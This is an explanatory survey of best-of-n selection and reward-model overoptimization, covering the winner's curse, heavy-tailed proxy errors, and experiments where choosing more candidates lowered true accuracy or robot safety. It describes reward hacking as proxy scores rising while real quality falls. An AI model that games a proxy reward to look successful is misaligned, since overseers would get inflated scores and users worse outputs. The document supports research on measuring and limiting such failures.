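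Scoring errors cancel out in the comparison only if they are the same for every output in the batch. A reward model that overrates all long answers by the same amount still favors them over short ones.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured both kinds of error in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its current instruction. The system tested them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. All four were compared with the same current version on the same questions, so a lucky score for that version lowered all four measured gains equally. Such shared errors made up roughly half of the noise variance. They couldn't affect which new version ranked first, but they could affect whether the system kept it.

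With 16 test questions, most of the winner's lead was usually luck. On fresh questions, the winner's advantage over the average version in its round was 1% to 51% of the measured advantage, depending on the model and task. The measured advantages were 5.0 percentage points too high on average. Shrinking them by a factor estimated from a run's own data brought the average to within 0.6 points of the fresh result.

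The errors built up over many rounds because the system kept reusing the same questions. By the end of a run, the score on those questions exceeded accuracy on fresh ones by 13 to 20 points when the system reused 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. Neither a Bayesian acceptance rule nor a second test on separate questions led to better final instructions than keeping whatever scored highest.

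To get an unbiased estimate of the result, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing with one proxy and then measuring the winner with another whose errors are independent. Hu and Tang did this by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removed the average bias, but the estimate for a single run was still typically off by about 6 points.

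## When more candidates lower the true value

The winner's curse makes the chosen output look better than it is, but in the normal example above, its average true value still rose with every extra candidate. *Overoptimization* occurs when, past some n, drawing more candidates lowers the returned output's average true value while its proxy score keeps rising. Shrinking all the scores towards their mean doesn't prevent this, because the system still returns the same output.

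*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the point where the decline begins the "hacking threshold". The paper presents the decline as a form of the winner's curse, but in the normal example the curse occurs at every n above 1 and there is no threshold.

The true value may fall from its peak and still be higher than that of a single random draw from the base policy. If it falls below that level, the system would do better to ignore the score.

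### The calibration curve

Gui and colleagues reduce the whole question to the shape of one curve. Sort the base policy's outputs for a task by proxy score, and let Q(u) be the average true value of the outputs at rank u. This is the *calibration curve*. The winner's rank has density n u^(n−1), and a winner at rank u is worth Q(u) on average, so

average true value of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

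As n grows, the weight moves towards u = 1, and the result approaches the height of the curve at its very top.

Suppose that a score orders 99% of outputs perfectly, and that the true value of each of these outputs equals its rank. The remaining 1% are worthless, but the score puts them at the top. The integral then comes to n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1):

| Candidates (n) | Average true value |
|---|---|
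| 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.05 |

This score puts 98% of random pairs in the right order. Even so, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 outputs is barely better than choosing one at random, and choosing the highest-scoring of 100 is clearly worse than choosing at random.

The same approach gives the effect of a single extra candidate. The newcomer matters only if it outscores the current leader. The leader is below rank u with probability u^n, and the newcomer is above u with probability 1 − u. When both happen, the result picks up whatever the curve gains or loses at u. The change in average true value from n to n + 1 candidates is therefore

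∫ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u).

If the curve never falls, adding candidates never lowers the true value on average. A decline requires a stretch of the curve where higher-scoring outputs have lower true value. When n is large, that stretch has to lie among the top ranks. For the step from 64 to 65 candidates, the weight u^n (1 − u) is greatest at rank 64/65, or about 98.5%.

If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, the true value of best-of-n also has a single peak, possibly at n = 1. Each further candidate shifts weight from the rising part of the curve to the falling part, so once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one will help. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that the true value of best-of-n, which is an average over the curve, can't have more turning points than the curve, though it can have fewer.

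A curve averaged over many tasks may have several bends even if each task's curve has only one peak. For example, easy tasks might peak at a lower rank than hard ones.

### Whether a decline is inevitable

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem is weaker than its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", implies. It states that as the number of candidates n grows, the average true value either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The average can therefore improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. According to their analysis, it improves and then declines only if the calibration curve rises at the lowest ranks and falls at the highest. If the curve keeps rising up to the highest rank, drawing more candidates never lowers the average true value.

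Even the limit of one turning point needs more than the theorem assumes, which is only that the true value is bounded and not negative. Suppose that outputs ranked between 50% and 90% are worth 1, the top 0.1% are also worth 1, and all the others are worth 0. The average true value of best-of-n is then

0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

The true value rises to 0.61 at three candidates, falls to 0.05 at 45, and climbs again to 0.99 at 5,000. The proof is wrong because it applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. But the result of Gui and colleagues shows that the claim still holds when the calibration curve has at most one turning point.

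### Random errors and their tails

Whether the curve bends down depends on the errors in the score. The simplest case is a proxy score that equals the true value plus a random error, where the error is independent of the true value. Let half of the base policy's outputs be good, with a true value of 1, and half bad, with a true value of 0. A good output reaches a score of s if its error is s − 1, while a bad one needs an error of s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output with score s is good are

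(density of the error at s − 1) / (density of the error at s).

The table compares three error distributions, each with a scale of 1. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink exponentially. Student's t distribution has *heavy tails*, which shrink more slowly than exponentially, so extreme errors are more common.

| Score | Good outputs at that score, normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
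|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | practically 100% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

A bad output always needs one more unit of error than a good one to reach the same score. With normal errors, that extra unit becomes less likely as the score rises, so a very high score is almost proof that the output is good. With Laplace errors, the extra unit is about 2.7 times less likely at any score above 1, so raising the score further adds no evidence of quality. With the heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so the share of good outputs peaks at 76%, at a score of 2.3, and then falls back toward the 50% expected from a random draw.

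Gui and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any bounded true value. As n grows, the true value of the best-of-n output approaches the best the base policy can produce if the errors are normal, levels off somewhere between the average and the best if they are Laplace, and returns to the base policy's average if they are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, some finite n must be best, provided that some n beats a random draw. With Student's t errors and equal numbers of good and bad outputs, they calculate that the best n is 11 for 3 degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 for 5. The best n is practically the same whether the errors have a scale of 1 or 3. The scale mainly affects how much selection gains at that n.

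They also find that if the logarithm of the density of this kind of error never curves upwards, as with normal and Laplace errors, the calibration curve can't fall, whatever the distribution of true values. For any other error distribution of this kind, the curve falls somewhere for some pair of true values.

Adding candidates can lower the true value even when the score and true value are highly correlated. Gui and colleagues simulated correlations from 0.5 to 0.95 with up to 512 candidates. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, the true value eventually fell at every correlation as candidates were added. The decline started later and was smaller when the correlation was higher.

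With ν = 30 degrees of freedom, they saw no decline, although their theorem implies that one must eventually occur. When the number of candidates n is large, the selected output's lead in true value over the base policy's average shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν). At 512 candidates this factor is still 0.81 for ν = 30, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Selection is at a disadvantage when the true value is bounded, because a score far above the bound can only come from error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines true values with no upper limit. It considers outputs whose score exceeds a threshold t as t rises, which has much the same effect as increasing n. The error is again independent of the true value.

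If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently thinner tail, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the base policy's average as the number of candidates grows. This is called catastrophic Goodhart. Roughly, the true value's tail is thin enough if the chance of a true value above t shrinks faster than the chance of an error above t, by a little more than a factor of t. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, the average true value instead grows without limit.

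*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the blog post that grew into this paper, explains the difference by comparing the ways a high score can arise. If a true value and an error are both standard normal and add up to 6, the split 3 + 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as 0 + 6, so a high score usually reflects some of each. If both instead have densities proportional to exp(−√|x|) and add up to 100, the split 0 + 100 is about 60 times as likely as 50 + 50. Nearly the whole score then comes from one source, which is almost always error if errors have the heavier tail.

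When true values have a heavier tail than the proxy's errors, very high scores mostly belong to outputs that are exceptionally good. Heavy-tailed scores therefore don't prove that adding candidates will lower the true value.

One commenter on the post objected to the word "catastrophic", since the worst result in these theorems is no worse than not selecting at all. The authors replied that they were thinking of "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. They added that when errors are independent, selection can't lower the average true value below what it would be without selection.

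The paper mainly concerns reinforcement learning, where heavy-tailed errors make the usual penalty on KL divergence ineffective. Suppose one output in a million has an error above 1,000. A model trained to produce such outputs once in a thousand times raises its average score by about a point or more, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.006 nats. Its true value hardly changes, because 99.9% of its outputs are the same as before. If one output in a trillion has an error above a million, the same gain requires a divergence of only about 0.00001 nats. Best-of-n would need about 1,000 candidates, or 5.9 nats, to return a one-in-a-million output once in a thousand tasks.

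Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They used one called Starling 7B to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. The result for 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous. A direct search for sequences that Starling would overrate reached a reward of only about 2.2, compared with about 0.3 for the Llama model's ordinary output. This is evidence for thin tails, but a sample of 16,000 texts is too small to show much about outputs much rarer than one in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues also expect real errors to depend on the true value.

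### Larger errors for worse outputs

That dependence can do more harm than heavy tails. A reward model might rate competent answers consistently and strange, broken ones erratically. Suppose its scores are unbiased for every output, with normally distributed errors that vary more for bad outputs than for good ones. Gui and colleagues prove that as n grows, the winner's true value approaches the level where the errors vary most. If that level is below the base policy's average, best-of-n ends up worse than a random draw.

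This follows from the formula for the normal distribution. The logarithm of its density at score s contains the term −s²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error. The term containing the true value grows only in proportion to s, so at a high enough score, a difference in σ outweighs any difference in true value.

In one set of simulations, Gui and colleagues spread the true values evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and made the score's errors about seven times as variable for the worst outputs as for the best. In the most extreme case, the average true value fell by 1.94 between its peak and n = 512, ending below the level of random choice. In one of the failing cases, the score still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

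Percentage errors can have the same effect. Suppose the true value is a profit or a loss, and the score is that value times a random factor normally distributed around 1. Large profits and large losses then have the most variable scores. If the worst possible loss is bigger than the best possible profit, the true value of the output chosen by best-of-n approaches the worst loss as the number of candidates grows.

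It follows that making a score more accurate for good outputs alone can make selection worse. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives an example with standard normal true values and independent normal errors of standard deviation 2. Strong selection then raises the true value without limit. Now remove the error for every output whose true value is above 1 or below −1. The highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary outputs with large errors, and the average true value levels off. (The comment puts the limit at 0, but it is 1, since among the ordinary outputs those worth nearly 1 need the smallest error.)

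In these examples the error is still random. The relationship between proxy and goal can also break down systematically at extreme values, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *extremal Goodhart*. Garrabrant's earlier post continues its basketball example with Robert Wadlow, who was the tallest person on record at 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk. The disorder that made him so tall does not affect ordinary tall people, so no one would have predicted its effects by studying them.

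Another commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes the same point about smiles. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of lifeless copies of smiling faces. The commenter therefore finds it implausible to treat the error as independent noise. The post's authors agree that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, but they chose independent errors to show that selection can fail even without it. An extremal failure appears on the calibration curve as a drop at the highest proxy scores, and the formula for best-of-n applies unchanged.

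### Correct answers against incorrect ones

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues describe best-of-n as a contest between the correct answers and the incorrect ones. If a share p of the base policy's answers is correct, a large batch contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. The system succeeds when the top-scoring correct answer scores higher than the top-scoring incorrect one. Otherwise it returns an *overrated failure*, a bad candidate that the proxy score ranks above the good ones.

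Whether selecting by score helps depends on different features of the scores in small and large batches. With two candidates, the score matters only when one is correct and the other is not. Two candidates therefore beat one exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With very many candidates, the selected answer comes from whichever group, correct or incorrect, has the heavier upper tail of scores. These two conditions can combine in four ways, which produce the same four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues list.

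Suppose the scores in both groups are normally distributed. The highest of n scores is then roughly the group's mean plus √(2 log n) times its standard deviation. If the correct answers have the higher mean and the incorrect ones the larger standard deviation, the advantage from the mean stays fixed as n grows, while the advantage from the standard deviation keeps increasing, so the success rate first rises and then falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues often found this combination of means and standard deviations in the scores of real reward models. The earlier result that normal errors are harmless still holds, because it assumes that errors are equally variable for good and bad outputs.

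Setting the two highest scores equal gives the crossover:

n* = exp((mean gap)² / (2 (spread gap)²)),

where the spread gap is the difference between the two standard deviations. For a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. A spread gap of 0.3 gives about 260, and 0.2 gives about 270,000. A modest error in estimating the spreads can therefore change n* enormously.

Yano and colleagues point out that the crossover marks a scale, not the exact optimum. The next table shows success rates calculated directly from the two normal distributions, assuming half of all answers are correct and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.

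| Spread gap | Crossover n* | Best n | Success at best n | Success at n = 64 | Success at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 65% | 50% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 260 | about 15 | 71% | 69% | 57% |

The crossover is close to the best n in the first row, but about 17 times too large in the second. The formula estimates the n at which the highest incorrect score reaches the highest correct one, and the success rate starts falling well before that. It also ignores the share of correct answers, and √(2 log n) overstates the highest score in small batches. In the second row, though, choosing n = 64 instead of 15 lowers the success rate by only two percentage points.

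Sriraman and Block prove a more general version of this trade-off for the win rate, the probability that the returned output beats a random draw. Their bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better policy is the sum of two terms. One grows with n and with the share of random pairs that the score misorders. The other shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain the kind of output the better policy would produce. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee that any selection rule can give. But a disastrous answer lowers the win rate no more than any other lost comparison, so a selection rule can have a good win rate and still occasionally return an output that does great harm.

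### Faults too rare to notice

As the bound on rare outputs showed, a fault confined to the top fraction d of ranks has little effect while n is far below 1/d. But the true value can start to fall well before n reaches 1/d. In the example with worthless outputs in the top 1%, 1/d is 100 and the true value peaks at about 10 candidates. The benefit of another candidate shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the harm starts at about d, so the two balance when n is close to 1/√d.

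Steady improvement in a trial doesn't rule out a later decline. Suppose two scores have the same normal errors, except that the second gives one output in a million a heavy-tailed error. With up to 1,000 candidates, the average true values of the outputs they select differ by at most 0.1% of the range of true values. With enough candidates, the first score selects the best outputs the base policy can produce, but the average true value under the second falls back to the base policy's average. Halving the share of outputs with heavy-tailed errors only doubles the number of candidates for which the two scores give similar results.

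Gui and colleagues prove that, for any results measured up to some n, another calibration curve fits them as closely as one likes and still returns best-of-n to the base policy's average at larger n. They therefore advise engineers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

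## What experiments on language models found

In theory, best-of-n can keep improving, level off or decline as n grows, depending on the score's errors among the top-ranked outputs. Experiments with real reward models have produced all three results, and researchers disagree about which is typical.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues published one of the first reports of a decline. Their arithmetic verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ranked up to 3,200 solutions per test problem. Accuracy rose until about 400 solutions and then fell. They suggested that a longer search eventually finds too many wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. For their main results they used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with much less computation. The test favoured the verifier, which had trained on model-written solutions to the same kind of problem.

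### A gold model in place of people

A program can check answers to arithmetic problems, but to judge responses to written instructions, Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. A base policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, and the answer that the gold model scored higher in each pair counted as the better one. The researchers kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two even smaller proxies that ranked answers barely better than chance. Each remaining proxy then chose among n answers, and the gold model scored its choice.

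As n grew, the gold score first rose and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The curves for best-of-n fit the formula

gold score = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy, and zero is the base policy's average score. Multiplied out, this is ad − bd². Its slope is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b). The gold score peaks there, at a²/(4b), and is back at the base policy's level when d = a/b. That is twice the d of the peak, and so four times its KL divergence.

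Suppose that a proxy's gold score peaks at 64 candidates. The formula then fixes the rest of the curve:

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the greatest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 69% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 87% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 40% |
| 890,000 | 12.7 | 0% |

The curve is flat near its peak. Drawing about 16 times the optimal number of candidates loses only an eighth of the gain, so the mistake mainly wastes computation.

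Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the gold score after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new scores well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data because the prediction could have failed. They found no comparably good formula for the proxy score, and their fits underestimated how high it would climb. Taken literally, the formula for the gold score also predicts that the score falls without limit as n grows, which no experiment can confirm.

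"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" traces the two constants to different errors. Random noise in the proxy keeps a lower than the proxy score would suggest, as in the winner's curse. The paper attributes b mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores stop tracking the gold model's. b decreased smoothly as proxies got larger, roughly linearly with the logarithm of their size.

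More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once had no effect.

A base policy with 6 billion parameters wrote better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and so at almost the same n. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The proxy's errors therefore did about as much harm with the larger policy as with the smaller one, although two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

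### What the gold model can stand for

A gold model scores every answer consistently and with few resources, which made n = 60,000 practical. Researchers can also use it to measure exactly how selection affects a standard that the proxy has learned imperfectly.

The gold model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. Gao and colleagues point out that people's comparisons can fail to reflect what they want, for example when a labeler picks an answer that only appears to do the job. An experiment that treats the gold model as the truth can't measure this error. They also warn that different reward models are substantially correlated. The proxies and the gold model were all versions of GPT-3, so they may overrate the same answers. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. If the gold model also overrates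 length, its score won't reflect all of the harm.

The gold model's labels were also unusually consistent. They never contradict one another, while the human labelers of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another only about two thirds of the time. These conditions probably make overoptimization look milder than it would with human judges. However, the gold model's scores may be unreliable for the unusual answers that get the highest proxy score out of 60,000, so part of the measured decline could be error in the gold scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the n at which people would notice a decline.

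### Problems with known answers

Later experiments mostly avoid this difficulty by using problems with known answers, so the true value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This standard is narrow because a lucky guess counts as much as a sound argument, but it doesn't depend on another reward model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drew about 20,000 answers per problem from several small language models and simulated best-of-n on random batches of them. They used GSM8K, the arithmetic problems that Cobbe and colleagues had collected; MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems; and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The table shows how choosing among 8,192 answers from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini changed accuracy compared with a single answer:

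| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-based (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-based (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM (about 8 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K, 4 for MATH and 6 for MMLU, so the only clear loss is OASST's on GSM8K, where accuracy rose at first and later fell below that of a single answer. The gains elsewhere don't prove steady improvement, because accuracy could have been higher at a smaller n. But some of Huang and colleagues' curves of accuracy against n never turn down.

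*From Curiosity to Caution* reports larger declines, again mostly with OASST. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers per problem:

| Problems | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Formatting may explain some of this. The instructions asked for the final answer on its own line after a fixed marker. In one example, OASST gave its highest score among 1,000 answers to a long solution that was wrong and also lacked that line. If the scorer ignores the format but the checker depends on it, selection can lower accuracy without making the reasoning worse. The 1.7% on BigBench-Hard fits this explanation, since many of its tasks are multiple choice and random guessing would do better. Such a drop still matters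 to a user who needs the format, but it is weaker evidence about whether reward models can recognise good reasoning.

### Falling on some problems, rising on average

Yano and colleagues used far more answers, with 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the answers.

For the four reward models with tabulated results, accuracy over the whole collection was still rising at n = 8,192. With the best of them, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192. On the problems that the researchers labelled as reward hacking, the same model's accuracy stayed at about 16% up to n = 512 and then fell to 5% at n = 8,192, but gains on other problems outweighed these losses.

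The steep drop at the end partly reflects the size of the pool. A batch of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 usually contains the pool's highest-scoring answer, so the result for each problem depends largely on whether that one answer is correct. This makes the result a noisy estimate of what would happen with fresh answers.

In 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score and incorrect answers had a larger spread. With normally distributed scores, that combination leads to an eventual decline, and Yano and colleagues take it as evidence that reward hacking is frequent in practice. Their pooled results are reason for more caution. Where the spreads are close, the decline may start at an n far larger than anyone would use. The scores were also often not normal. For one reward model, the scores of incorrect answers passed a standard test of normality on only 5% of the MATH problems examined.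 On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail at the bottom than at the top with all six reward models, so much of their extra spread came from very low scores, which don't help a wrong answer get chosen.

### Rare failures, mostly in code

Gui and colleagues measured how often real reward models fail at the top ranks. In their own experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Of the 16 combinations of reward model, dataset and scoring condition, only one had a decline that was statistically distinguishable from zero.

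Tulu-3, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored answers to MATH problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked when it chose from n = 4 answers and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). When the questions were included, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and then fell by only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

In the failing case, the researchers gave the scorer each answer without its question, formatted as if the user had written it. The unfamiliar format may have done as much damage as the missing question. When the researchers kept the usual chat format but replaced each question with a note that it had been omitted, the peak moved to n = 96 and the fall was again within the noise. The fall was also within the noise when they paired the answers with the wrong questions. Both results count against blaming the failure on the missing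 question alone. The failing case is therefore a poor example of ordinary use, but it shows how quickly selection can go wrong when engineers give a scorer input in the wrong form.

For a broader count, Gui and colleagues turned to a public collection with 32 answers per problem, written by four models that included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They paired 13 reward models with five tasks, 65 combinations in all, and checked whether the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. This happened in six combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems:

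| Reward model | Correct program outscores incorrect one | Best n | Fall by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus met the researchers' strict test for a rise followed by a fall. For the four models with a best n of 1, selection was harmful from the start. These four also ranked correct programs above incorrect ones less than half the time, and choosing between two candidates does worse than taking one exactly when a model does this.

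The wrong programs that ranked highest were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors and to include a description of the function. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the reward models responded to signs of careful work when they couldn't distinguish correct programs from wrong ones.

### General rule or special case

*From Curiosity to Caution* treats the rise and fall of accuracy as a common result of best-of-n, while Gui and colleagues call failures at the top ranks rare. Both studies scored GSM8K answers with the same 1-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. In the first, accuracy rose and then clearly fell. In the second, it peaked at n = 12 and was 0.7 points lower at n = 256, which is within the noise. The reward model alone evidently doesn't determine the outcome. The studies used answers from different language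 models, and the first went up to n = 512.

The results also depend on how the experiments were done. Gui and colleagues' mathematics results typically have a margin of error of about 2 points, so they could miss a smaller decline. They tested their 65 combinations with at most 32 candidates, too few to reveal a fault confined to the top 0.1% of answers. The opposing evidence in *From Curiosity to Caution* comes mostly from OASST, an older and fairly small reward model. The researchers chose it because it outperformed others of similar size, but larger ones did better in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

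The narrower reading has better support for average accuracy on problems with known answers. When the scorer suits the task, average accuracy usually rises and then levels off as the number of candidates grows to a few hundred. Even a large scorer can be unsuitable, as with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, which made results worse on Python problems. The general reading has better support for individual problems, since Yano and colleagues found that accuracy fell on some problems while the average rose. It may also hold for much larger numbers of candidates, where there is little data.

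It is unclear whether these findings apply to current systems, because the models that wrote the answers in these newer experiments all date from 2024 or earlier. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two base policies suggests that a stronger one does not necessarily shift the peak, but both models were very small by today's standards.

### Whether benchmarks predict the outcome

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. As the simulations showed, this measure can miss errors in how a model scores the highest-ranked answers.

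On real data, ranking accuracy predicted well when a limit on n would help. Gui and colleagues split each of the 65 combinations in half, chose the best limit using one half, and checked on the other whether it helped. It reliably helped in 9 of 130 checks. When one of these 9 is paired at random with one of the other 121, ranking accuracy identifies the one where the limit reliably helped 97% of the time. The researchers' own measure, based on the top ranks, does so 98% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The spread of the scores, which can be measured without correct answers, did worse than chance. Only nine checks showed a reliable benefit, and eight of them came from the same programming problems, so the evidence is limited.

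Gao and colleagues found weak evidence in the same direction. Proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons tended to reach similar gold scores at n = 1,000, whether their accuracy came from model size or from training data.

Gui and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on the same task and the same models' answers that best-of-n would use, whereas a published benchmark averages over other tasks and answers. Yano and colleagues chose their reward models from the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark and still found many problems on which accuracy fell. Even a result for the right task can mislead if the answers come from a different model. On MBPP+, the four programs that Eurus ranked highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when a Llama model had written them, and 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku had.

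## Robot actions and program code chosen by score

When best-of-n chooses among robot movements or programs, the system executes the candidate with the highest score, so a bad candidate that the proxy scores too highly can break something or hurt someone. A wrong answer to a test problem only lowers the accuracy score.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) applies best-of-n to such a model. Each candidate is a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, then chooses again from its new position, so a single task can involve dozens of selections.

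Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested choosing robot actions by score in simulation, with up to 75 candidate action sequences per decision. Their 60 task cases came from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which a robot has to finish a job without gripping objects wrongly or touching obstacles or simulated human hands. The robot followed the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps before choosing again, for at most 200 steps.

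The verifier was a physics simulator that predicted the next five steps for each candidate. Half of the score depended on safety and half on progress with the task. Because the robot's world was also simulated, the researchers could start from a perfect verifier and add three known errors. One error moved the predicted position of each object at random, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction. The other two made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The errors affected only the scores, not the robot's actual movements.

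Over all 60 cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty verifiers and to 49.8% with the perfect one. The share of episodes with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one. The faulty verifiers therefore achieved about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. With 600 episodes per setting, the fall from 10.3% to 9.1% could easily be due to chance.

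| Verifier, choosing among 75 candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Perfect | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Random position errors did the most damage because of the winner's curse. The chosen movements averaged a score of 0.190 in the faulty simulator but only 0.020 in the accurate one. With the other two types of error, the accurate score was more than 80% of the faulty score.

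More candidates did make things worse on some tasks. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, in order to show the effect:

| Tasks and verifier error | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
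| Handing over a soda can, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

The soda and banana results come from ten episodes per setting. A fall from five successes to one would happen by chance about one time in seven, even if the example had not been chosen after seeing the results. The human-safety result is firmer. With 18 runs per case instead of 10, safe completion still fell from 77% to 64%, but stayed above 80% with the perfect verifier. The obstacle result weakened with the extra runs.

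Not all of these examples fit the definition of overoptimization, which requires the proxy score to keep rising. In the first two rows, it fell along with the outcomes. The easiest obstacle tasks with position errors fit better. Between 30 and 75 candidates, the average proxy score of the chosen movements rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while their accurate score fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

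### Unsafe movements with a perfect safety score

The robot can choose an unsafe movement in two ways. In an *accepted unsafe choice*, the verifier predicts the violation, but the movement's progress score outweighs the penalty. This can happen even with a perfect verifier. In a *missed unsafe choice*, the verifier wrongly predicts no violation.

A stricter rule, "safety-first" selection, eliminates accepted unsafe choices by discarding every candidate with a predicted violation and taking the one with the most progress from the rest. The researchers applied this rule to saved decisions from 40 of the cases, with random position errors in the verifier. It made 95 missed unsafe choices when it could use only the first 5 candidates at each decision, and 161 when it could use all 75.

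Some of this increase comes from 268 decisions in which none of the first five candidates looked safe. The rule chose nothing in those cases, and the researchers left them out of the count. With 50 or more candidates, at least one always looked safe, so the robot never had occasion to stop. Nobody tested whether stopping would have been safe.

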